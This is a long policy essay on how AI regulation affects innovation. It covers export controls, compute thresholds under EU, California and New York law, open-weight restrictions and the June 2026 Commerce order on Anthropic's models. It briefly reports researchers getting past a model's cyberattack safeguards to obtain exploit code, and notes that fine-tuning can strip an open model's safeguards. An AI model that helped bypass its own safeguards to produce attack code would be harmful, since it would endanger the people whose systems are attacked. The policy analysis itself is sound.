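Economists have measured how export controls affect American companies' finances much better than how they affect innovation. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and colleagues studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent on average, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank loans later declined. They also stopped doing business with some Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and showed no sign of replacing the lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries. The $130 billion reflects investors' expectations and does not measure lost research, but lower profits could reduce research because companies use profits to pay for much of it.

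Satellites are the usual example of the harm export controls can do over a longer period. In the late 1990s two American companies, Loral and Hughes, faced allegations that they might have given China technology when they launched satellites on Chinese rockets. From March 1999 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, so even a harmless part could need a State Department licence. By industry figures, the American share of world revenue from making satellites fell from about 63 percent in the late 1990s to a little over 40 percent by the mid-2000s. European manufacturers advertised satellites without American parts, and China launched some of them. Most commercial satellites left the weapons list in 2014.

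That decline roughly matches the standard for a sharp loss set out earlier in size and duration, though it was in sales, not inventions. The rules probably caused only part of it, because demand for communications satellites collapsed around 2000 and European manufacturers were improving anyway. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, companies attributed about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to the rules, a small part of the industry's revenue. Small suppliers probably suffered most, because their paperwork costs nearly as much as a large company's.

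AI chips have followed a similar course in China but not elsewhere. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company has lost practically all of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips, and Huawei has become the main supplier. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in early 2025 after a new licence requirement stopped sales of one chip it had designed for China. But while the satellite makers had no boom to make up for lost exports, Nvidia's total sales have grown enormously because other customers have bought nearly everything it could make. So far, the controls have not left Nvidia short of money for research.

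The controls have also done some of what the US government wanted. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had little reason to exaggerate the ban's effect. Companies have also ordered millions of workstation cards after rejecting a similar one as poor value, so they are evidently short of computing power too. American restrictions on chip-making equipment have made it harder for Chinese manufacturers to supply the missing chips.

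It is less clear how much this shortage has slowed the models themselves. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which rivalled leading American ones at the end of 2024, on about 2,000 H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, and the United States banned its sale to China in 2023, so V3 shows what a company could do with chips allowed under the earlier limits. More recent estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind suggest a modest delay at the frontier. A chip shortage may affect how many people can use a model, and how many experiments its developers can run, more than it affects the quality of their best release.

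## Rules triggered by the amount of training compute

A compute threshold applies only to developers who use more than a set number of operations to train a model. Unlike export controls, it doesn't restrict who may buy powerful chips. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have chosen thresholds as their main way to regulate powerful AI without burdening small companies, universities and hobbyists.

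Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, give several reasons for regulating by training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and therefore potentially more dangerous. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and others can check it afterwards. The most capable models also cost millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold exempts developers who can't spend that much.

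### The laws in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must evaluate the model, test it against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, according to its guidelines, republished by PPC Land (2025). The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

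A lighter set of European duties, such as documenting the model and respecting copyright, starts at 10²³ operations. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* reports that Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be. According to the think tank interface, developers who release their models openly are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

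The United States lost its national threshold in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order that set it. California's legislature passed a bill with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold but mainly requires companies to disclose what they are doing.

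The law (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets rules for two groups of developers. Anyone who trains a model above the compute limit must publish basic facts about it on release and report critical safety incidents. Companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These companies must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Nobody needs a licence to train or release a model. A start-up that adapts another company's large model is outside the law unless it exceeds the compute limit itself.

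New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It uses the same two tests as California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also exempts academic research at the state's universities and makes large developers pay for the office that supervises them.

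| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit (operations) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |

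### How many developers, and at what cost

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models from 12 developers that probably exceeded the European limit. Two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, also appeared to exceed 10²⁶ operations, though the estimate for Claude was speculative. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies.

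The number of models above these limits is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 models above the European limit by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens of models would pass that limit within months. The number of companies should grow more slowly, since each one releases several models. California and New York also have the revenue test, which keeps most duties away from a start-up however much compute it buys, but the EU has no such protection.

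Compliance looks cheap for companies of this size. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the think tank The Future Society, estimates that meeting the strictest draft of the European rules would cost about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶. The think tank assumed, among other things, that a developer would hire five extra people for at least three months. The cost is 1.34 percent of the investment in the smaller model and 0.07 percent of the investment in the larger one. Most of it is fixed, so the burden relative to investment is about twenty times as large for the smaller developer. This is a good reason to have a threshold, although The Future Society wanted strict duties from 10²⁴ operations upwards.

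American estimates are in hours of work. The US Commerce Department expected a reporting rule proposed under the 2023 order to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that industry groups called this far too low. He asked three chatbots for estimates, which ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. The same method gave 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, according to the think tank AEI. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, but even 2,810 hours at $200 an hour would cost less than $600,000, about a tenth of one percent of the revenue at which the main duties begin.

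These estimates leave out what companies lose by delaying releases or dropping projects to avoid scrutiny. The laws are too new for anyone to have measured those losses. But because the laws cover so few companies and don't require them to get permission, they are very unlikely to have come close to sharply reducing innovation.

### What French firms did below their limit

A threshold can also affect developers below it, if they hold back to avoid crossing it. The best evidence is Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen's study of French labour law. French firms that reach 50 employees must set up a works council, share profits with staff and follow a costlier procedure for mass layoffs, among other duties.

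The economists linked French firms' tax records to their patents. The dip in patenting just below 50 employees could mean that unambitious firms gather there, so the economists also looked at changes in foreign demand for each firm's exports, which a firm can't control. Firms just below the limit responded weakly to these changes, which suggests that the law itself held them back. The 5.7 percent estimate comes from an economic model fitted to these patterns, so it is less certain than the patterns.

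The missing inventions were mostly minor, judging by citations in later patents. A breakthrough is worth the cost of the fiftieth employee, but a small improvement that brings in a few more customers may not be.

The French result applies only partly to compute thresholds. Successful firms tend to hire people, so thousands of French firms approach the employee limit without aiming for it. Few developers come near 10²⁵ operations, and those that do have chosen to spend tens of millions of dollars on a single model. The duties triggered by compute are also small compared with that expense, whereas the French duties continue for as long as a firm stays above the limit. The American revenue test is more like the French limit, because a company can reach $500 million by selling more.

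An AI developer just below a compute limit can also look for methods that get more out of the same compute, an option the French firms mostly lacked. A threshold may therefore redirect research towards efficiency instead of reducing it, and efficient methods make a threshold obsolete. If a government lowered the limit until hundreds of ordinary companies were close to it, the French losses would become a much better guide to the limit's effects.

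### What wears a threshold down

The main problem with these rules is algorithmic progress, which lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. Researchers led by Anson Ho at Epoch AI studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold reduction each year, though their data would fit anything from about 1.8-fold to 5-fold. In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated a yearly reduction of 16-fold to 60-fold, depending on how he averaged the results.

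The two estimates measure different things. Ho's team measured how well models predict text, which mostly reflects the first and longest stage of training. Scher used scores on tests of skills such as reasoning and programming, which later training stages can improve a great deal with little compute. He also measured how much compute followers needed to reach a level that someone else had already reached. Followers can learn from the leader's published methods, and sometimes from its model's answers, without the leader's compute counting towards their total. Some developers may also have trained their models to do well on these tests. Scher warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

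For a threshold, the compute needed to catch up matters more than the compute needed to be first, so the true figure is probably well above three. For example, DeepSeek's V3 came out less than two years after GPT-4 and was a much better model, but training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. That is below both the European and the American limits. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models were still below California's limit, even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

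Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also helps developers who are catching up. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). New York dropped that clause from the final law, and SB 53 has no equivalent. The original model still needs a large training run, so a compute threshold can slow the arrival of a new capability more than its spread.

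Developers can also improve results by letting a model work longer on each question. OpenAI's o1 and o3, for instance, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The extra computing happens during inference, so it doesn't count towards a training threshold. Epoch AI could not work out these models' training compute from their test scores, but thinks smaller versions such as o3-mini were probably below the European limit.

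### Training in many places at once

The thresholds discussed so far depend on someone running a large data centre and being accountable for what happens there. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two ways this is changing. In distributed training, one company spreads a run over several of its own sites, usually because no single site has enough electricity. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, as Google did Gemini 1.5. A threshold is still easy to apply in this case, because the total number of operations is the same wherever the chips are and the same company remains responsible.

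In decentralised training, many people contribute chips over the internet, and ideally nobody is in charge. The best-known early example is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that the start-up Prime Intellect and its volunteers trained in 2024 on data-centre chips on three continents. They used about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the run needed about 6 × 10²² operations, which is below the EU's lowest limit. Grok-3, released a few months later, took more than 7,000 times as many by Epoch AI's estimate.

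Decentralised training runs have since grown, but even the largest is tiny compared with a leading run. Kryś and colleagues found that early models trained this way did worse on tests than others of similar size, perhaps because their makers mainly wanted to prove that the method worked. New techniques reduce the data that chips have to exchange, often by a factor of 500. But large companies can use the same techniques and have far more chips, so Kryś and colleagues expect them to stay ahead.

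Decentralised training would matter more for a rule against a fixed capability than for one aimed at the frontier. If the compute needed fell far enough, volunteers could train a model with that capability, and a regulator might have no company to fine or data centre to inspect.

### How long until one card is enough?

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a gaming card sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, a high rate even for one of today's best. Over a year, or about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, it performs about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today therefore needs about 317 times as many as the card can perform in a year.

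If methods become *g* times more efficient each year, the same capability needs 10²⁴/*g*ᵗ operations after *t* years. The card can perform that many operations within a year once *g*ᵗ reaches 317, so *t* = ln(317)/ln(*g*). The first row of the table gives *t* for three values of *g*, and the other rows repeat the calculation for models at the European and American limits.

| Compute needed today (operations) | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 60 |
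|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 5.2 years | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 10²⁵ | 7.3 years | 3.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 10²⁶ | 9.4 years | 4.5 years | 2.5 years |

The calculation ignores memory, which may be the greater obstacle. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes for every weight, so a card with 32 gigabytes can train a model of about two billion weights. The smallest Llama 3 model has eight billion, and Meta used roughly 7 × 10²³ operations to train it. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) avoids this memory limit by training one part of a model at a time, with a few gigabytes per chip. But Toth and Oprisa have only tried the method on small models, and their company is promoting it.

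*g* may also be lower for small training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the sources of the gains between 2012 and 2023. Ho's estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000 times, but the improvements they could test on small models, together with others reported elsewhere, accounted for a gain of less than 100 times. Much of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is a *g* of only about 1.5, and at that rate the card would need almost 14 years to reach today's 10²⁴ model.

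Other omissions make the estimated wait too long, because cards get faster every few years and an enthusiast or a university department can own several. The wait could also be longer than estimated, because a developer runs many experiments before the final training run, and a hobbyist would have to skip them or copy their results. The hobbyist also needs the efficient methods to be public, and companies already keep many of them secret.

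Epoch AI's central projection is that the compute used in the largest training run will also grow, by a factor of 4.6 a year until 2030. If that rate held for the 5.2 years in the table's first cell, the leading developers would by then be using about 3,000 times as much compute as now. The home-made model would be far behind theirs, which is reassuring if the danger comes from the world's most capable system, but much less so if it comes from a capability that already exists.

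### Raising or lowering the limit

Defenders of thresholds know that these numbers go out of date. Pistillo and colleagues propose using a threshold as a filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and they want every threshold to come with a way of updating it. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* reports a warning from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress that cost-based tests can flag harmless systems and miss small, risky ones. Using thresholds as filters answers the first part of this objection, because the developer of a harmless model that is flagged would lose only the time and money spent on the closer look. A dangerous model that falls below the threshold would still be missed.

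Regulators who update a limit must still choose whether it should follow the frontier or a fixed capability, a distinction Toner makes. To keep covering only the leading developers, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to rise with the largest training runs. If those runs grew 4.6-fold a year, the limit would reach about 10²⁸ after three years. To keep covering every model as capable as a 10²⁶ model is today, the limit would have to fall as methods improve. After three years it would be below 4 × 10²⁴ with *g* at 3, and at 10²³ with *g* at 10, where Epoch AI had already found hundreds of models.

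The first choice spares small developers but exempts models that would have needed scrutiny three years earlier. That may be acceptable if people have learned to handle such models safely by then. The second choice continues to cover models with that capability, but it also reaches developers for whom compliance is a serious cost, and eventually universities and hobbyists. New York's exemption would protect the universities, however capable their models are. Some treaty proposals would set much lower limits than any current law because their supporters think the capability itself is too dangerous.

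California requires a state department to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions so that they still cover the most advanced models and well-resourced companies. Any change would then require the legislature to act. The EU can move faster because the Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law, but Bertuzzi found that it had not committed to doing so, even though experts and member governments had asked. The Commission's power to designate individual models is more promising, since it could regulate one capable model below the threshold without lowering the threshold for everyone. But to use this power, officials would have to know that the model exists and find a developer who can still control it.

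SB 53's opening findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law to address it.

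## Releasing and restricting model weights

A compute threshold lets regulators impose requirements on the company that trains a model. But if that company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and share it, and the company can no longer stop them. How long restricting weights could delay such use depends on how soon other developers publish an equally capable model and how soon such a model can run on consumer hardware.

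### How far behind home computers are

Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a gaming card can run models about as good as the best of six to twelve months earlier. Newer scores suggest that this still holds. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, a Qwen model with 35 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 144.9 in February 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models of its time, had scored 144.6 about eleven months earlier. The Qwen model fits into the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory if the user rounds each weight to half a byte. The margin of error on its score could change the lag by several months. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

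The best open models of any size are closer to the frontier. Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the gap has averaged four months since January, slightly more than the three months they found the previous October. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a shrinking gap in hacking skills. Two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Open models were somewhat further behind on long tasks that resemble a real attack.

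The largest open models still need a server. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they fill about 1,400 gigabytes, more than 40 times the memory of an RTX 5090. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its weights for each word it produces. This saves computing but little memory, because the weights it needs change from word to word, so all of them have to be quickly accessible. Most of them could be kept on an ordinary disk, but an answer would then take a very long time.

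Small models keep improving, however. In a talk titled *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. Since GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best closed models, models on home computers would then trail the best closed models by nearly two years, a longer lag than Epoch AI's index suggests.

A ban on publishing weights that applied only to the largest models would first affect people with servers that can run them. It would also slow home users indirectly, because developers often train small models on the answers of large ones.

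### Earlier attempts to hold weights back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but at first published only a much smaller version. It feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. Over the next nine months it released larger versions while it looked for misuse, and it published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of any. By then two young researchers from Brown University had trained their own copy with about $50,000 of rented computing.

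In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama models only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted the files on a public forum.

The US government first put model weights under export control in January 2025, in the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It deliberately left out open models, according to Just Security, a national security law site. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced plans to withdraw it. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

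### The order of 12 June 2026

A year later the same department went further than its withdrawn rule would have. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

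On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use Fable or Mythos inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable returned the next day.

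The department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence from that moment on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes such letters as a fairly common way to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The department had never used one to cut off every foreigner.

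According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. A 2018 law lets the department impose interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. A separate rule covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thought officials had some factual basis for worrying about those services, but saw no precedent for applying the rule to foreigners from every country.

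The larger dispute was about whether using a model counts as exporting it. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can be an export, as it was in the 1980s. But someone who uses Fable over the internet receives only its answers, not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department's rules do not treat potential access alone as a release of technology. The department had also long held that access to cloud software is not an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it had none.

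The government could reply that users can extract much of a model's ability by distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a counterexample from the rules for ordinary software, under which giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as an export, even though a skilled person can reverse-engineer its source code.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein took the government's case more seriously in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He calls the legal framework plausible and suggests another basis for it. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might be controlled. But because most answers are harmless, the government would then have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous ones. A control on the weights alone would have fitted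 the law best. It would hardly have affected the public, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, but it would have barred foreign researchers whom the company might need to fix the problem.

One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, so it did not have to defend the theory at length.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it later tested many weaker models and they found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also write the code that demonstrated the attack. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but other laboratories can repeat the test, whereas the government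 published no technical evidence. If the result is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from other models.

The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any company could download and use, regardless of borders. The legal site Lawfare calls the release the market's reply. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, but the order helped its advertising.

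Nobody has measured the losses from the interruption. It lasted less than three weeks, far too short to meet the standard for a sharp loss set out earlier, though foreign companies may now hesitate to depend on an American model that officials can switch off. The improved safeguards cause a smaller but continuing loss. Anthropic's new filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

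### The dispute over open models

A month later, the debate turned to open-weight models, which no company can switch off. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). According to the newsletter Interconnects, the lag behind the best closed or American models had shrunk from six to nine months, a disputed figure, to perhaps three to five. Within days, some Trump administration officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. China was weighing limits too, and might apply export restrictions to its own companies' AI technology, including open weights (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

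On 24 July, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights, PPC Land reports. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open models with open-source software, which supports most of the internet and which the US military uses. Some people accused Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never called for one.

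Amodei agreed with the letter that open models widen access and increase competition. But he rejected its claim that they necessarily make AI safer or help defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic argues in its statement that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones, and that publishing the weights matters much less than the Chinese state's support for those developers.

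These proposals would benefit Anthropic commercially, just as open models benefit companies such as Microsoft that rent out the computers to run them. But the case for testing is separate from the case against distillation, because a dangerous open model is equally dangerous whether its developer copied an American model or developed it independently.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argued that open weights slow AI down because investors will not pay for expensive research if a free model soon matches it. If he is right, restricting open weights could increase innovation. The International Center for Law & Economics replied that he misunderstood how markets create value. So far, competition from open models has not stopped money from reaching the developers of closed models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) puts Anthropic's annual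 revenue at more than $65 billion. It also reports that open models became good enough for much of the same work only in mid-2026, so investors may not have reacted yet.

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the US government had not banned Chinese models or put their makers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, for distillation. Officials and lawmakers were turning to support for American open models and bans on government purchases of Chinese ones, while Anthropic made distillation technically harder. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

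Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a broader Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, expected progress to be slow. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that a software trade group was still urging Congress in December to preserve access to open models.

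### What a ban could reach

A ban would work best against companies with something to lose. Most people download open models from a few websites, mainly Hugging Face, which could remove a forbidden file within minutes. War on the Rocks, a security policy site, urges Congress to begin extending software liability rules to the distribution of AI models, but leaves open whether platforms such as Hugging Face should have to check the models they offer. Cloud companies could refuse to run forbidden models, which would matter most for models as large as Kimi K3. Banks, hospitals and other businesses would probably stop using forbidden models because their lawyers would insist on it.

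The same ban could not delete copies that people had already downloaded. They could share these privately or through foreign websites, and criminals could rent servers in another country. A small model would be even harder to suppress, since its user needs only one copy and a gaming graphics card. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the related point that export controls can help only at the right chokepoints.

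Putting a Chinese developer such as Moonshot on the Entity List would not create such a chokepoint by itself. The list restricts what Americans may send to a company, so it could make chips harder for Moonshot to get, but Americans could still download its models.

Restrictions on model weights are most effective when they apply to the developer before publication. At that stage, Moonshot is subject to Chinese law but not American law. Because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models, the Chinese government could widen the gap between open and closed models more by blocking the release of the best ones than the US government could with a ban. Existing copies would remain, so this would delay new capabilities without removing old ones.

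### Are weights speech?

An American ban would also have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

The judges who sided with Daniel Bernstein in the 1990s treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. This reasoning fits model weights less well. Researchers learn a lot by studying published weights, but nobody can read billions of numbers to see what an author meant, and a training program set those numbers rather than a person choosing each one. A court might therefore see a weights file as more like a machine than a book.

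Even if weights are speech, the government could restrict them for some purposes. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did and not the ideas it expressed. The government could defend a ban on models with dangerous hacking capabilities in the same way.

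A ban on Chinese models would be harder to defend if its purpose was to keep Americans from reading their political answers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to Americans who asked for it. In January 2025 the court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. But it relied on the danger that China would collect data on TikTok's users, and a model run on a home computer need not send data to anyone.

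American courts have also set conditions for systems that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to decide quickly and to go to court itself to ban a film. A licensing system for weights could meet these conditions. The Commerce Department's June letter did not resemble such a system, because it was secret, took effect immediately and left others to go to court.

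### What open weights contribute

The most easily measured benefit of open models is their lower price. Several companies can offer the same open model, so they have to compete. The investor Tunguz calculated in July 2026 that the median leading open model cost about 15 percent less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest, a small DeepSeek model, about 90 percent less. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, 2025) estimates that users could save about $25 billion a year by switching whenever an open model was as good and cheaper. That estimate depends on the much larger price difference Nagle and Yue found in 2025, and most customers had chosen not to switch.

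Researchers can look inside an open model, change it and give others the exact version they tested. Cheaper access to closed models would not replace these benefits. In early 2025 a team from Stanford and other institutions turned an open Qwen model into one that reasons step by step by training it on 1,000 examples for 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. A start-up can adapt a model to medicine or law just as cheaply, without paying for the original training. People who download a model can also be sure of keeping it, unlike Fable's customers in June.

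No study has estimated how much research would disappear without open weights. Banning all of them could plausibly cause a loss above the one-third standard in fields that study how models work inside, because outside researchers could examine little except models they trained themselves. A ban on Chinese models alone would probably do less damage if American developers kept publishing good ones. It would still harm start-ups and universities that have built on Chinese models, because they would have to repeat that work.

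### What misuse has shown so far

Some people use open models to cause harm. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child abuse images, examined one month of posts on a single dark-web forum. It found nearly 3,000 illegal images made with AI. It also reported that offenders were running openly available image models on their own computers, where no company could see what they were doing or cut off their access.

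It is less clear how much open models add to cyberattacks. Attackers can use cheap open models, but without them some would pay for closed models or buy illegally resold access to them. Victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

The developer of a closed model can at least act when it discovers misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, were using Claude against about 30 organisations. It closed their accounts and warned the organisations. Moonshot could not respond this way to someone running Kimi K3 on a private server. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards with a little extra training.

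Closed models give defenders only a temporary advantage. If open models match the hacking skills of closed ones after four to seven months, defenders have that long to find and repair flaws before attackers can use comparable tools without supervision. A restriction that doubled the delay could prevent a lot of damage, but only if defenders used the extra time to fix more flaws.

### Tests, delays and filtered data

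Governments could require tests before publication instead of banning open weights. The tests would have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. OpenAI ran a test like this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model. Releasing the weights might have slightly increased the biological abilities available from open models, but OpenAI judged the increase small enough to publish them.

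A legal duty to run such tests would reduce innovation far less than a ban, because most models would pass. A Chinese developer could ignore the duty, although American websites and cloud providers could refuse untested models. The tests would also have to be repeated as people found better ways to use old models, and by then the weights would be public. A power to block unsafe models, as in the Senate draft, can likewise stop a new open model from being released but cannot recall an old one.

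Staged access gives selected people a model before everyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos so that defenders could fix software flaws first. Developers of open models could do something similar by offering a model only through their own servers for a few months, then publishing the weights if tests and early use revealed no serious danger. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights only 11 days after announcing the model, which left little time for outside testing. Britain's AI Security Institute had planned to test K3 only once the weights were public. Giving the weights themselves to selected outsiders is riskier because they can leak, as Llama's did in 2023 after Meta shared them with researchers.

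A developer can also try to keep a model from learning the most dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some, they first removed documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. A simple search for suspicious terms flagged possible documents, and in some versions a second AI model was then used to check them more closely. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

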